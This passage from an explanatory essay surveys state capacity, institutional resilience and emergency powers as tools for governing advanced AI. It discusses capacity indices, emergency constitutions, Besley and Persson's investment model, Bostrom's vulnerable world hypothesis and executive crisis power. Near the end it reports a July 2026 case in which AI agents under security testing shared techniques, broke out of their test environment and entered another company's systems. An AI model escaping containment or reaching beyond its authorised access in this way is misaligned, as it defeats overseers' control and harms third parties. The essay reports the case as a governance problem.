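# State capacity, institutional resilience and emergency powers in the long-run governance of AI

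## What state capacity, institutional resilience and emergency powers mean

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its policies, whatever they are. Institutional resilience is the ability of institutions to absorb a shock, keep working, and change afterwards without losing accountability. Emergency powers are legal powers that let an executive act for a limited time without some of the usual consent, procedures or limits that protect rights. All three ideas come from the study of ordinary government, disasters and wars, and are now relevant to the governance of artificial intelligence.

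Criminals or hostile states might use the most capable AI models in cyber, chemical or biological attacks. An AI system might also act outside human direction in a way that nobody can readily stop, which researchers call loss of control. Private companies, known as frontier developers, train most of the leading general-purpose models, so a government that wants to prevent these harms has to work through those companies or overrule them. People who say they want a strong state for this purpose might mean quite different things. Some think the long-run outcome depends mainly on strong, accountable institutions that governments build beforehand, while others think it will depend on centralised or emergency action when the danger appears.

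### State capacity and the two kinds of state power

A government can be capable without being democratic or having good aims. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not it is democratic. He left democracy out partly because development agencies commonly hold that democracy and good administration support each other, and nobody can test that belief if the definition of one includes the other. The same problem arises with AI if "capacity" is defined to include accountability, because capable states would then stay accountable by definition.

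Keeping goals out of the definition is harder. Fukuyama reports an objection from the political scientist Bo Rothstein that a state with efficient concentration camp guards is not clearly better governed than one whose guards take bribes. Fukuyama accepts that leaving goals out is awkward, but replies that once they count, it is hard to know where to stop. He asks whether the US military would become low-quality because a critic disapproves of the invasion of Iraq. He sets the moral question aside and focuses on things that virtually all governments want, such as education, health and public safety. This helps less with AI, where governments may want opposite things. A highly capable state could restrain a dangerous project or speed it up.

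The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished despotic power from infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of things that rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. People who fear a strong state usually fear this power rather than the state's competence. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across the whole territory. The Chinese emperor in theory owned all of China and could do as he wished with anyone in it, but he had difficulty reaching subjects who lived out of his sight. A modern democracy cannot execute people on a whim, but it taxes incomes at source, holds records on everyone, and enforces its decisions almost anywhere within a day.

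Since a state can be high or low on each kind of power, Mann described four types. The feudal state is low on both, and governs through magnates, clerics and towns that it does not control. The imperial state has despotic power but little reach. The bureaucratic state, Mann's label for the capitalist democracies, has great reach, but groups outside the state set its goals. The authoritarian state is high on both, and Mann considered Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union close to this type. He thought the two dictatorships had probably given up some reach for despotic power, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as "despotically weak" Britain did. Mann made this single comparison in passing, but it counts against the common assumption that unchecked rulers get more done.

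In these terms, an emergency decree temporarily expands despotic power. It does not create the inspectors, engineers and records that make up infrastructural power, so a government that lacks them when a crisis begins will mostly still lack them immediately after the decree.

The two kinds of power are less separate in practice than in analysis. Mann thought that a state with more reach makes more binding rules, and so becomes more likely to dominate individuals and minorities. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), published in *Theory and Society*, similarly argues that infrastructural power can come to serve despotic ends, especially in wartime.

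### How researchers measure capacity

Nobody can observe state capacity directly, so some researchers infer it from results. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor et al.) gives the example of a scholar who used vaccination rates as a sign of administrative capability. But a low rate may mean either that the government could not vaccinate people or that it did not try.

Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, tried to get nearer to the ability itself. They left despotic power out, on the ground that it belongs to the type of regime, and settled on three dimensions:

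- Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue. Their indicators include tax revenue as a share of GDP and the share of taxes that comes from income, which is much harder to tax than goods crossing a border.
- Coercive capacity is the ability to keep order and defend the territory. Here they used military spending, numbers of soldiers and police, and experts' ratings of law and order.
- Administrative capacity is the ability to develop policy, deliver services and regulate commerce. Ratings of the bureaucracy count here, and so does how often the state manages to hold a census.

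Altogether they gathered 21 indicators for the years 1960 to 2015, covering up to 163 countries in a given year. Their statistical model treats each indicator as a noisy reading of something hidden. In its simplest form, for a given country and year,

x = c + λy + ε

where x is the observed indicator, y is the country's hidden capacity, λ is how strongly capacity moves that indicator, c is a constant and ε is error. With many indicators and many years, the model can work backwards to a probable value of y.

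Hanson and Sigman then tried to estimate three hidden quantities from the data, one per dimension, but only the version with a single quantity consistently converged on an answer. They interpret this as a sign that the three dimensions reinforce one another: taxes pay for police and clerks, who in turn make it possible to collect taxes. That may be right, but the same result would also appear if the available indicators were too coarse to distinguish the dimensions.

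The resulting score tracks how well governments handle at least one practical task, returning undeliverable mail. Another research team had posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and timed their return. Hanson and Sigman found that, among countries of similar income, a score one point higher (on a scale from roughly −2.3 to 3) was associated with about 21 percentage points more letters returned and a wait about 69 days shorter. Singapore had one of the 25 highest scores in 2015, which suggests that the score doesn't simply measure democracy.

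Hanson and Sigman's measure misses a good deal, though. The number of police officers per head barely correlates with the final score (0.03), and they concede that the measure may not capture the part of coercive capacity that comes from security personnel. Tax revenue depends on what a state chooses to raise as well as what it can raise. Fukuyama points out that the United States raised far more revenue in the two world wars than it chose to in peacetime. He also warns that national averages hide differences between agencies, and cites work on more than 300 federal agencies in Brazil, a country known for "islands of excellence" within an uneven state.

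That last gap is serious for AI, because governing it may depend on whether one office of a few hundred people can test a model and understand the result, and none of the 21 indicators bears on that. The series also stops in 2015. QoG's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, an entry in a Swedish catalogue of government data, lists the last update as December 2020. A high score is some evidence that a government could build a competent AI regulator if it wanted one, but no evidence that it has done so.

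### Resilience

Capacity is the ability to carry out a plan, while resilience concerns what happens when events wreck it. The term "resilience" came into wide use through ecology. In 1973 Crawford Holling, who studied spruce budworm outbreaks in Canadian forests, proposed that an ecosystem can have several stable states, and that the interesting question is how much disturbance it can take before it tips from one into another. Keck and Sakdapolrak (2013), in *What Is Social Resilience?*, trace the idea from there into the study of societies and divide social resilience into three capacities.

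Coping capacity is the ability to get through a shock. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience requires balancing the capacities to cope, adapt, and transform* gives the example of a household that uses its savings to get through a drought. Adaptive capacity is the ability to learn and adjust while keeping the system's core functions, as when a city rewrites its zoning rules after a flood. Transformative capacity is the ability to replace arrangements that no longer work, which the Centre considers the hardest of the three to foster.

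Coping, adaptation and transformation can conflict. A government that copes very well may feel no pressure to adapt, and successful adaptation can prolong a system that ought to be replaced. Critics whom Keck and Sakdapolrak discuss argue more broadly that the concept of resilience favours the status quo, because it counts a system's survival as success regardless of whom the system serves. Keck and Sakdapolrak respond by giving transformation equal standing and by calling resilience a political matter as well as a technical one. The criticism still has force for governments under stress, since a ruler who gets through a crisis by cancelling elections has coped in the bare sense. The definition of institutional resilience at the start of this section therefore includes the condition about accountability.

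In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) applied the scheme to AI. They propose scoring a country on its vulnerability, its coping capacity and its adaptive capacity, which includes transformation, and they sketch indicators for cyberattacks and for chemical or biological attacks. Stockpiles of medical countermeasures count towards coping capacity, and a pipeline of trained security staff counts towards adaptive capacity. They treat state capacity as one of the background conditions that make a society more or less vulnerable, so on their account it contributes to resilience but is not the same thing. When they tried the scheme on Australia, they found that nobody knows what score would be adequate. No country has yet been through such shocks on a scale that would make it possible to calibrate one.

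### What a state of emergency changes

A state of emergency is the formal declaration that brings emergency powers into force. A country's emergency constitution is the part of its constitution that sets out who may declare a state of emergency, when, for how long and with what powers. France introduced the first modern example in 1795. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, report that about 90 percent of countries have such provisions today, up from less than 60 percent in 1850. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency at least once between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 did so over health concerns during the COVID pandemic.

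A declaration of emergency typically suspends some rights, often including freedom of movement, assembly and the press, and shifts power from parliament and the courts to the executive. The head of state may be able to issue decrees, police may be allowed to search homes without a warrant, and soldiers may be deployed inside the country. Some constitutions also protect the government's position. Armenia's 1995 constitution, for example, ruled out a vote of no confidence during an emergency.

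The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt built an index with six elements to compare these rules across countries. They called it the Indicator of Emergency Powers in their 2016 paper of the same title, and an Index in their later book. A higher score means more power for the executive.

| Element | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The legislature, or another body such as a court, declares the emergency | The government or its head declares it |
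| Approval | The legislature or another outside body must approve | Nobody need approve |
| Conditions | Only war and natural disaster qualify | "Internal security" or "general danger" is enough |
| Dissolution | Parliament must stay in being | The executive may dissolve parliament |
| Rights | No right lapses | Every right may lapse |
| Censorship and expropriation | Neither is lawful | The state may take property without due compensation |

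The index is the sum of six elements, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the total is rescaled in the same way. The first three elements measure how hard it is to declare an emergency, and the last three measure how much a government gains by declaring one. Ghana's 1957 constitution scores 0.14, its 1969 constitution scores 0.51, and Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71. The average is 0.31 for both democracies and autocracies, which is a reason not to read the index as a measure of how freely a government behaves. The index covers only constitutional text, so it leaves out powers conferred by ordinary statutes and whether rulers obey the text.

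The six elements also leave out how an emergency ends, and this omission matters more for what follows. In republican Rome, emergencies lapsed automatically after six months. This was an early form of sunset clause, a provision that ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. By 2017 about 36 percent of the constitutions in one dataset set a time limit and required the legislature's consent to any extension, up from just under 19 percent in 1979. Where such limits are missing or weak, critics fear a ratchet, in which powers gained in a crisis shrink only partly when it is over. They also fear autocratization, a sudden or gradual decline in a country's democratic attributes. The rally effect, a rise in support for leaders at the start of a crisis, may make both easier.

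None of the grounds for an emergency that the index counts is specific to AI, so a government responding to an AI disaster would have to use one of the existing grounds. About a quarter of emergency constitutions in 2017 named "general danger", which looks broad enough to cover almost anything.

### Centralised is not the same as emergency

How many bodies make decisions is a separate question from what kind of law they act under, though writers on AI sometimes conflate the two. A centralised response places decisions, or AI development itself, in one body. A parliament can do that by ordinary legislation after years of debate, and an emergency measure can leave decisions with many bodies.

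| | Ordinary law | Emergency powers |
|---|---|---|
| **One body decides** | A legislature votes to pool public money and computing power in a single national AI laboratory | After a loss-of-control incident, a president declares an emergency and puts every frontier developer under one ministry |
| **Many bodies decide** | Health services stockpile medicines, firms patch their software, and buyers of synthetic DNA face routine screening | During an AI-assisted cyberattack, a decree suspends procurement rules so that each city and power company can choose its own defences |

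Gandhi and colleagues list the measures in the lower left cell, among others. The measures in the other three cells are hypothetical. A system of independent verifiers, which the state licenses or appoints to test whether developers meet safety standards, would also belong in the lower left cell.

The distinction matters because evidence about one column or row does not transfer to the other. If emergency decrees outlast their purpose, we can infer little from that about a national laboratory that has a statute, a budget and a parliamentary committee overseeing it. Similarly, showing that a single project would be safer than a race between companies does not yet give a reason to create that project by decree.

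### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state that persists for a very long time and is hard to reverse. Ecologists use the word for a milder, passing phase. In the cycle that Keck and Sakdapolrak describe, a system grows, enters a phase of "stagnation, rigidity and lock-in", collapses, and then reorganises. The worry about AI is a lock-in that never collapses. For example, a regime might use AI to watch and police its subjects so thoroughly that no opposition can form.

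The longer a bad arrangement is likely to last, the more the decision to create it matters. If the arrangement has a 10 percent chance of being undone in any decade, it will last about a century on average. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the average rises to about ten thousand years. The harm in any given year is the same, but the expected total is a hundred times as large.

Political institutions rarely come close to that. Emergency constitutions are among the more persistent. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt, only seventeen countries have ever discarded theirs. Most of those soon wrote a new one, and only Austria has gone without one since. Yet countries often rewrite the provisions, as Ghana did within twelve years.

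If AI did make some arrangements nearly permanent, the quality of institutions in the years just before would matter far more than it normally does. A later legislature can ordinarily repair a poor decision by a weak one, but after a lock-in there may be no legislature with the power to do so. A great deal would therefore depend on who could object, inspect and call a halt in the years before it. This is a reason to build good institutions early, but it does not rule out emergency action. A fast, forceful intervention might be the only way to stop a company or a general from making their own position permanent. A president might also use such an intervention to make his own position permanent, and people living through it could find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

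## The case for building state capacity before a crisis

A government can sign a decree in an afternoon, but it needs much longer to hire people who can test an AI model, set up a secure way for companies to report to them, and pass laws that let officials act on the results. People who want governments to build capacity early think this difference in speed matters most.

### Long lead times

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, develop this argument at length. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. "Optionality" is their word for keeping many choices open. They make four assumptions:

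- AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which they call transformative AI, might really arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such large civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

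In a preview of the essay, Winter and Bullock listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), which announced the finished essay, does not include this assumption. The argument doesn't depend on it, since someone who expects AI to do more harm than good has at least as much reason to want a competent regulator.

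This uncertainty is why Winter and Bullock would not write detailed rules yet. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind one of the leading systems. If the governor had not vetoed the bill, California would have needed a new one to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would rather let an agency write and update such definitions.

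Long lead times make waiting dangerous, because an agency learns to handle companies' secrets, or to interpret a safety test, mainly by doing it. Without those lead times, uncertainty could equally justify doing nothing until more is known. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced systems report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government dropped the proposed rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock would bring back something similar and add protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft, and far more hiring.

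They call the plan radical because it would have governments commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital. They think this is justified because the stakes of a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution far exceed any budget. By their estimate, even a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing would have an expected benefit a thousand times its cost. This goes too far, because the remaining five percent is a chance of "some positive impact", and they don't estimate how large. The same arithmetic would justify nearly any proposal, so it can't help an official choose between two of them, and political capital runs out sooner than money does. The case can rest on the milder claim that the measures cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. If AI progress stalled, most of them would be unnecessary, but governments would have lost little except money.

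### Resilience outside government

A sceptic is most likely to reject the assumption about the next ten years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower transition but still recommend preparing. Narayanan says in his slides for the paper that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. The two call their picture the median outcome, not a certainty. They want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risk, and they want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

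Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they answer a writer who agrees that AI's economic effects look ordinary so far but thinks its cyber and biological risks justify restrictions on what companies can release. Downes, a commentator who mostly disagrees with the essay, summarises their complaints: extraordinary interventions tend to restrict activity because of harms that have not happened yet, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of governance. Resilience would instead consist of many small measures, though Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for them. They add, in a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2026) quotes, that getting better at ordinary policymaking is hard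 but would help with every later technology too.

People with such different forecasts both recommend early preparation, which counts in its favour. Winter and Bullock mainly want a government that can intervene, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly want a society that can withstand a shock. A country could have one without the other, such as well-patched software and full medicine stockpiles but nobody who can evaluate a new model.

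*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Bernardi and colleagues, gives a reason to prepare society as well as the regulator. According to Gandhi and colleagues, it argues that safeguards on AI models will protect people less and less as training costs fall and more powerful systems come into use without safeguards. The paper therefore traces the chain of causes behind each threat and looks for places to break it.

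Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in hospital software, a criminal exploits the flaw, and the hospital has to cancel operations. Safeguards on the model can only prevent the first step. A quick patch would stop the criminal from exploiting the flaw, and a hospital that could run on paper for a week would not have to cancel operations. Both would still help if the criminal used a model with no safeguards. But a president can't create the ability to do either by order on the day of the attack.

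### Resilience and the race for advanced AI

Jackson (2026), writing for the think tank RAND in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience could win a country the race to develop advanced AI, though some people worry that spending time on it would lose the race. He points out that the benefits of advanced AI arrive over years, as do the costs of accidents and misuse. He borrows from another researcher, Ding, the image of a sprint to develop the technology followed by a marathon of putting it to use. Success in the marathon depends on the total benefit minus the costs.

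Jackson expects those costs to arise regularly with AI. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because failures combine in ways nobody can foresee. Companies are now adding AI agents, which act on their own, to such systems. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing these agents.

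A hypothetical example shows how a late starter could overtake an early one. Country A gets advanced AI three years before country B, and each gains 100 units of benefit a year from it. A loses 40 units a year to accidents and misuse, while B, which prepared better, loses 20. A's net gain is 60 units a year and B's is 80. Twelve years after A started, each has accumulated 720 units, and B is ahead from then on.

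Jackson offers scenarios, not data, and limits the claim to futures between radical abundance and catastrophe. The invented example also assumes that A's advantage stays the same size. If A used its three years to build better AI, or to prevent B from catching up, B's lower losses might never matter. So his argument is a good answer to someone who thinks safety always weakens a country's competitive position, but a poor one to someone who expects whichever country gets ahead first to stay ahead permanently.

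### Measuring readiness

Governments that want to prepare need a way to assess their progress. Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to provide one. The table lists some of the proposed indicators under each of the framework's three headings.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Population health and density; presence of extremist groups; availability of weapons materials |
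| **Coping capacity** | Rate at which users install patches; number of security professionals | Emergency response plans; specialist training for responders and medics |
| **Adaptive capacity** | Local use of security standards; AI systems that predict threats | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; AI systems that detect outbreaks |

The data could come from questionnaires for local officials, from experts' ratings or from published statistics. Some of the measurements would be rough. For example, the suggested measure of the number of security professionals is a count of the country's users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

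In their trial on Australia, Gandhi and colleagues found a health security index with detailed data on biological risks, but no cybersecurity index with equally useful detail. They did not attempt an overall score, but they identified specific things to fix, including medical stockpiles, screening of purchases that could be used in a chemical or biological attack, and shortfalls in the cyber workforce. Such a list is probably more useful to a minister than a score would be. AI developers could also use the results, for instance by setting stricter safeguards on a model in countries with weak defences.

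The framework gives only a snapshot, and nobody yet knows how much weight each indicator deserves. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control but left it out because researchers have not yet defined it well enough to assess how well a society could deal with it. A country could therefore do well on every indicator and still be unready for one of the dangers people most often cite when they call for emergency powers.

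### Why a government might not invest

Even if building state capacity early would benefit a country, the government of the day may have little reason to pay for it. In *State Capacity, Conflict and Development*, Besley and Persson (2009) model state capacity as an investment that a government pays for now but can use only later, when it may have lost power.

The model has two periods and two groups, each with half the population. The group in power in period 1 inherits some fiscal capacity, such as tax inspectors and records, which limits the tax rate it can charge. It also inherits some legal capacity, such as courts and property registers, which limits how well it can support markets. It can't exceed those limits in period 1, but it can spend money to raise them for period 2. The other group takes power in period 2 with probability γ.

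The value of public money in period 2 depends on whether a common need arises, such as defence against a foreign enemy. With probability φ it does. Each unit of public money is then worth α to everyone, where α is more than 2, and whoever governs spends all of it on the common need. Otherwise the government gives all the revenue to its own supporters. They are half the population, so each of them receives 2 for every unit of revenue per head of the whole population, and the other group gets nothing.

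For the group in power today, the expected value of a unit of public money in period 2 is therefore

E = φα + (1 − φ)(1 − γ) × 2

The same unit in private hands is worth 1. The government invests in both kinds of capacity if E is greater than 1, but does not invest in fiscal capacity at all if E is less than 1. Either φ above one half or γ below one half is enough to make E greater than 1.

Greater political instability (a higher γ) always lowers E unless a common need is certain. A government that expects to lose power would be building a tax system for its opponents to use against its own supporters.

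How much the government invests depends on cost as well. It keeps adding fiscal capacity until

w(E − 1) = vF′

where w is income per head, v is the value of public money today, and F′ is the cost of the last small increase in the highest possible tax rate. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Besley and Persson. They assume that α = 3, w = 1 and v = 2, and that F′ is five times the increase in the tax rate.

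| Chance of a common need (φ) | Chance of losing power (γ) | E | Increase in the highest possible tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.04 | 10.4 percentage points |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 4.0 percentage points |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.92 | None |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.44 | 4.4 percentage points |

In the third row the government builds nothing, although public money would be worth 1.4 on average across the two groups. In the fourth row it is just as likely to lose power, but it invests because a common need is more likely.

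If a crisis is already under way, the government has more urgent things to buy, so v, the value of money today, is 3 instead of 2, and the increase in the first row shrinks from 10.4 points to about 6.9. This is a reason to build capacity in quiet times, though a crisis may also persuade people that more trouble is coming, which would push investment back up.

Besley and Persson find some support for the model in history. Countries that spent more of the years between 1816 and 1975 in external wars tend to have more fiscal and legal capacity today. Britain launched an income tax during the Napoleonic Wars, when its taxes reached 36 percent of GDP. They know of no systematic evidence on political stability, but they point to England after the revolution of 1688, where tax income rose to 20 percent of GDP while one party dominated parliament for more than 40 years. The wartime examples suggest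 that a common threat makes governments invest in capacity, but they complicate the case for building early because at least some of the investment happened during the wars rather than before them.

The model fits an AI agency less well than a tax office. Capacity never decays in the model, whereas an AI agency can lose its best people to companies that pay many times as much. The incentive probably still applies. Politicians who see AI as a danger to everyone have a reason to build an agency even if they expect to lose the next election, but they also have a reason not to if they expect their opponents to turn it against them. In a richer version of the model, Besley and Persson find that political institutions that give weight to the opposition's interests generally encourage investment in state capacity. Firm limits on what a future government may do with an AI agency might therefore make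 it easier to create one.

### Whether capacity comes too late

If institutions take years to build and AI advances faster than that, an agency may open only after the crisis it was meant to handle. Legislatures are slow even when their members broadly agree, and in 2023 the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law.

Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years and that a competent agency takes four years to build. A government that starts now has a 60 percent chance of being ready in time, and one that starts in three years has a 30 percent chance. The long time it takes to build an agency is therefore a reason to start soon. But if the danger is certain to arrive within three years, neither government will be ready.

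Some useful measures, such as a reporting rule for five companies, take much less than four years. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends controls that take effect automatically once AI systems show certain capabilities or certain kinds of incident occur. Officials would then debate the response in advance, while there is time.

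Emergency action would face the same shortage of people and information. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts that the US government will suddenly take over the development of advanced AI in a project like the Manhattan Project. Winter and Bullock doubt parts of his forecast, but reply that even this project would go better if the government already had qualified staff and good information. They are right, and this is a strong argument against relying on a decree alone. It is less reassuring for a government with two years left to prepare, particularly as both the US and the EU are struggling to fill their AI posts.

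### Whether it fails against an irreversible event

Resilience normally depends on surviving a shock and learning from it, which is impossible if the event kills everyone or puts a regime permanently in power. Halving the damage from every ordinary accident would do nothing to prevent such an event. Jackson leaves the most extreme outcomes out of his argument, and measures like a hospital's paper records seem unlikely to help with them.

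However, much of what a government can build in advance makes a disaster less likely. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to produce a biological weapon. Better security makes it harder for a hostile state to steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training and needed to run it. Gandhi and colleagues include measures that make harm less likely in adaptive capacity, along with those that make it less severe.

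Somebody also has to notice the danger in time. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Releasing it to the public without warning might have done serious harm, but would probably have been legal. A government with its own testers, or with a safe way for worried employees to report concerns, might hear about such a model before its release. It might then need only a short delay, whereas a government caught by surprise would resort to something much harsher.

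None of this guarantees that prevention will work. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation might no longer be enough if transformative AI were imminent and grave dangers were already appearing, and that governments might then have to regulate in earnest. They still did not recommend wider emergency powers, because a government could abuse them. In that situation, a government that had followed their advice would have better staff and information, but it might still lack the legal power to stop a company overnight.

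## The case for centralised and emergency action

Advocates of centralised action think some dangers would leave no time for ordinary politics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general argument for an authority strong enough to prevent such dangers. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule instead defend letting a president act freely once a crisis has begun.

### The urn of inventions

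In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix good with bad. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls so far by luck.

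Bostrom's main example starts from the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. A government could ban nuclear physics, but some of the expelled students would work out the reason for the ban, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. Sooner or later, people who wanted to destroy a city would be able to.

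The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

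- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, so nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

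Bostrom doubts that anyone could change the motives enough. Suppose 1,000 people would use a new weapon, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is between 1 and 1,000, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Halving that group to 500 helps only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000, which has a probability of log₁₀2 ÷ 3, or about 10 percent. If a million people would use the weapon, the range covers six factors of ten instead of three, so halving their number cuts the risk by only about 5 percent.

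This leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software interprets the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. If the tags cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. But domestic surveillance wouldn't stop two states from attacking each other if each feared that the other would strike first. To prevent that, Bostrom thinks the world needs an authority that can forbid all states to use a weapon and inspect them to check that they comply.

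Bostrom also argues against waiting for the danger to appear, because a surveillance system would take many years to build and there might be only hours or days of warning. One option is to build it early and leave it mostly unused. He therefore agrees with the advocates of early preparation about timing, but they want to prepare skills and defences, whereas he describes a means of control. He accepts that the system might become "turnkey totalitarianism", meaning that it could be used for oppression as soon as someone switched it on.

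Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims only to have found one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, which other reasons might outweigh. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

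The most capable AI models are still much harder to make than the nuclear weapon in Bostrom's thought experiment, which anyone could build from a battery, glass and metal. Training such a model takes large data centres and scarce specialists, so a government could monitor a few companies instead of everybody. Bostrom allows for a period like this, when a dangerous technology is still hard to use and screening a small group of experts makes a real difference. The period could end if training became cheap, or if somebody stole a model's weights and published them. His argument therefore supports firm control of frontier developers well before it supports making everyone wear a surveillance camera.

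His point about rivalry matters more for AI developers. He notes that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could force the leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone who takes greater risks. Such a race could end in disaster even if neither company wants one.

### Why the executive acts first

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Posner and Vermeule (2009) compare how the US government responded to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the financial crisis of 2008. They adopt the German jurist Carl Schmitt's claim that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis.

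Before a crisis, nobody knows who will gain or lose from a law about it, so no group of legislators has a strong reason to push for one. Once the crisis begins, hundreds of legislators working through committees and two chambers can't keep up with events. The president therefore acts alone, under whatever old laws are available. Franklin Roosevelt regulated the banks in 1933 under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. In 2008, officials rescued the insurance company AIG under a 1932 law that allowed loans but not the purchase of companies, so they structured what was in effect a purchase as a loan.

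The president then asks Congress for new powers and gets most of them. Congress authorised military force seven days after the 2001 attacks, and within 45 days it had passed the Patriot Act, which widened police surveillance. In 2008 it approved a $700 billion rescue of the financial system two weeks after the administration proposed it. Courts were slower, and the Supreme Court didn't rule on the merits of a case about presidential power over counterterrorism until 2004. Even when it ruled against the government in 2006 and 2008, it didn't order anyone's release.

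Posner and Vermeule add that the executive may know things it can't fully share. In both crises, they think, perhaps only experts with security clearances or privileged information really understood the threat. Their earlier book, *Terror in the Balance* (2007), argues that governments should have wide latitude to adjust liberties in an emergency, and that judges shouldn't second-guess security policy.

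The two crises are better evidence that presidents take charge than that they should. *Smoking Out the Alternatives to Dominant Executive Power* (2007), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, tries to support the second claim by arguing that US decision-makers have almost always preferred a dominant executive, which suggests that the choice is rational. But Posner and Vermeule themselves give another explanation for this preference, which is that leading legislators fear the public will blame them for obstructing the president. Legislators would presumably fear this whether or not the president was right.

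Posner and Vermeule would sacrifice legal constraints on the executive but keep political ones, according to New Rambler Review's *Review of TO THE EDGE*. They think that politics restrained President Bush in 2008, when he had lost much of his popularity and went to Congress instead of claiming, as he had after 2001, that he could defy statutes. This check depends on a later election in which voters can punish a mistake, so it would offer little protection against an AI disaster that nobody could reverse.

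Speed matters for AI at least as much as for terrorism, but the claim that the government has the best information is weaker. Intelligence agencies may know more than anyone else after a terrorist attack, whereas with AI the developers know most, and sometimes even they learn too late. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could find security flaws. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, about 1,200 agents exchanged techniques on an improvised message board, and some broke out of the test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, between 11 and 13 July. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates OpenAI's disclosure to late July. Even a president with unlimited power to shut down the test could not have used it in time unless someone had told him what was happening.

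Acting fast doesn't necessarily require unlimited discretion. Stephen Holmes, in *In Case of Emergency* (2009), points out that emergency manuals consist of rules written in advance. When cabin pressure drops on an aeroplane, parents who have learned to put on their own oxygen masks first don't need to deliberate. Governments could write similar rules for an AI emergency, although they would help less with a danger nobody had foreseen.

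### The cost of delay and the cost of a false alarm

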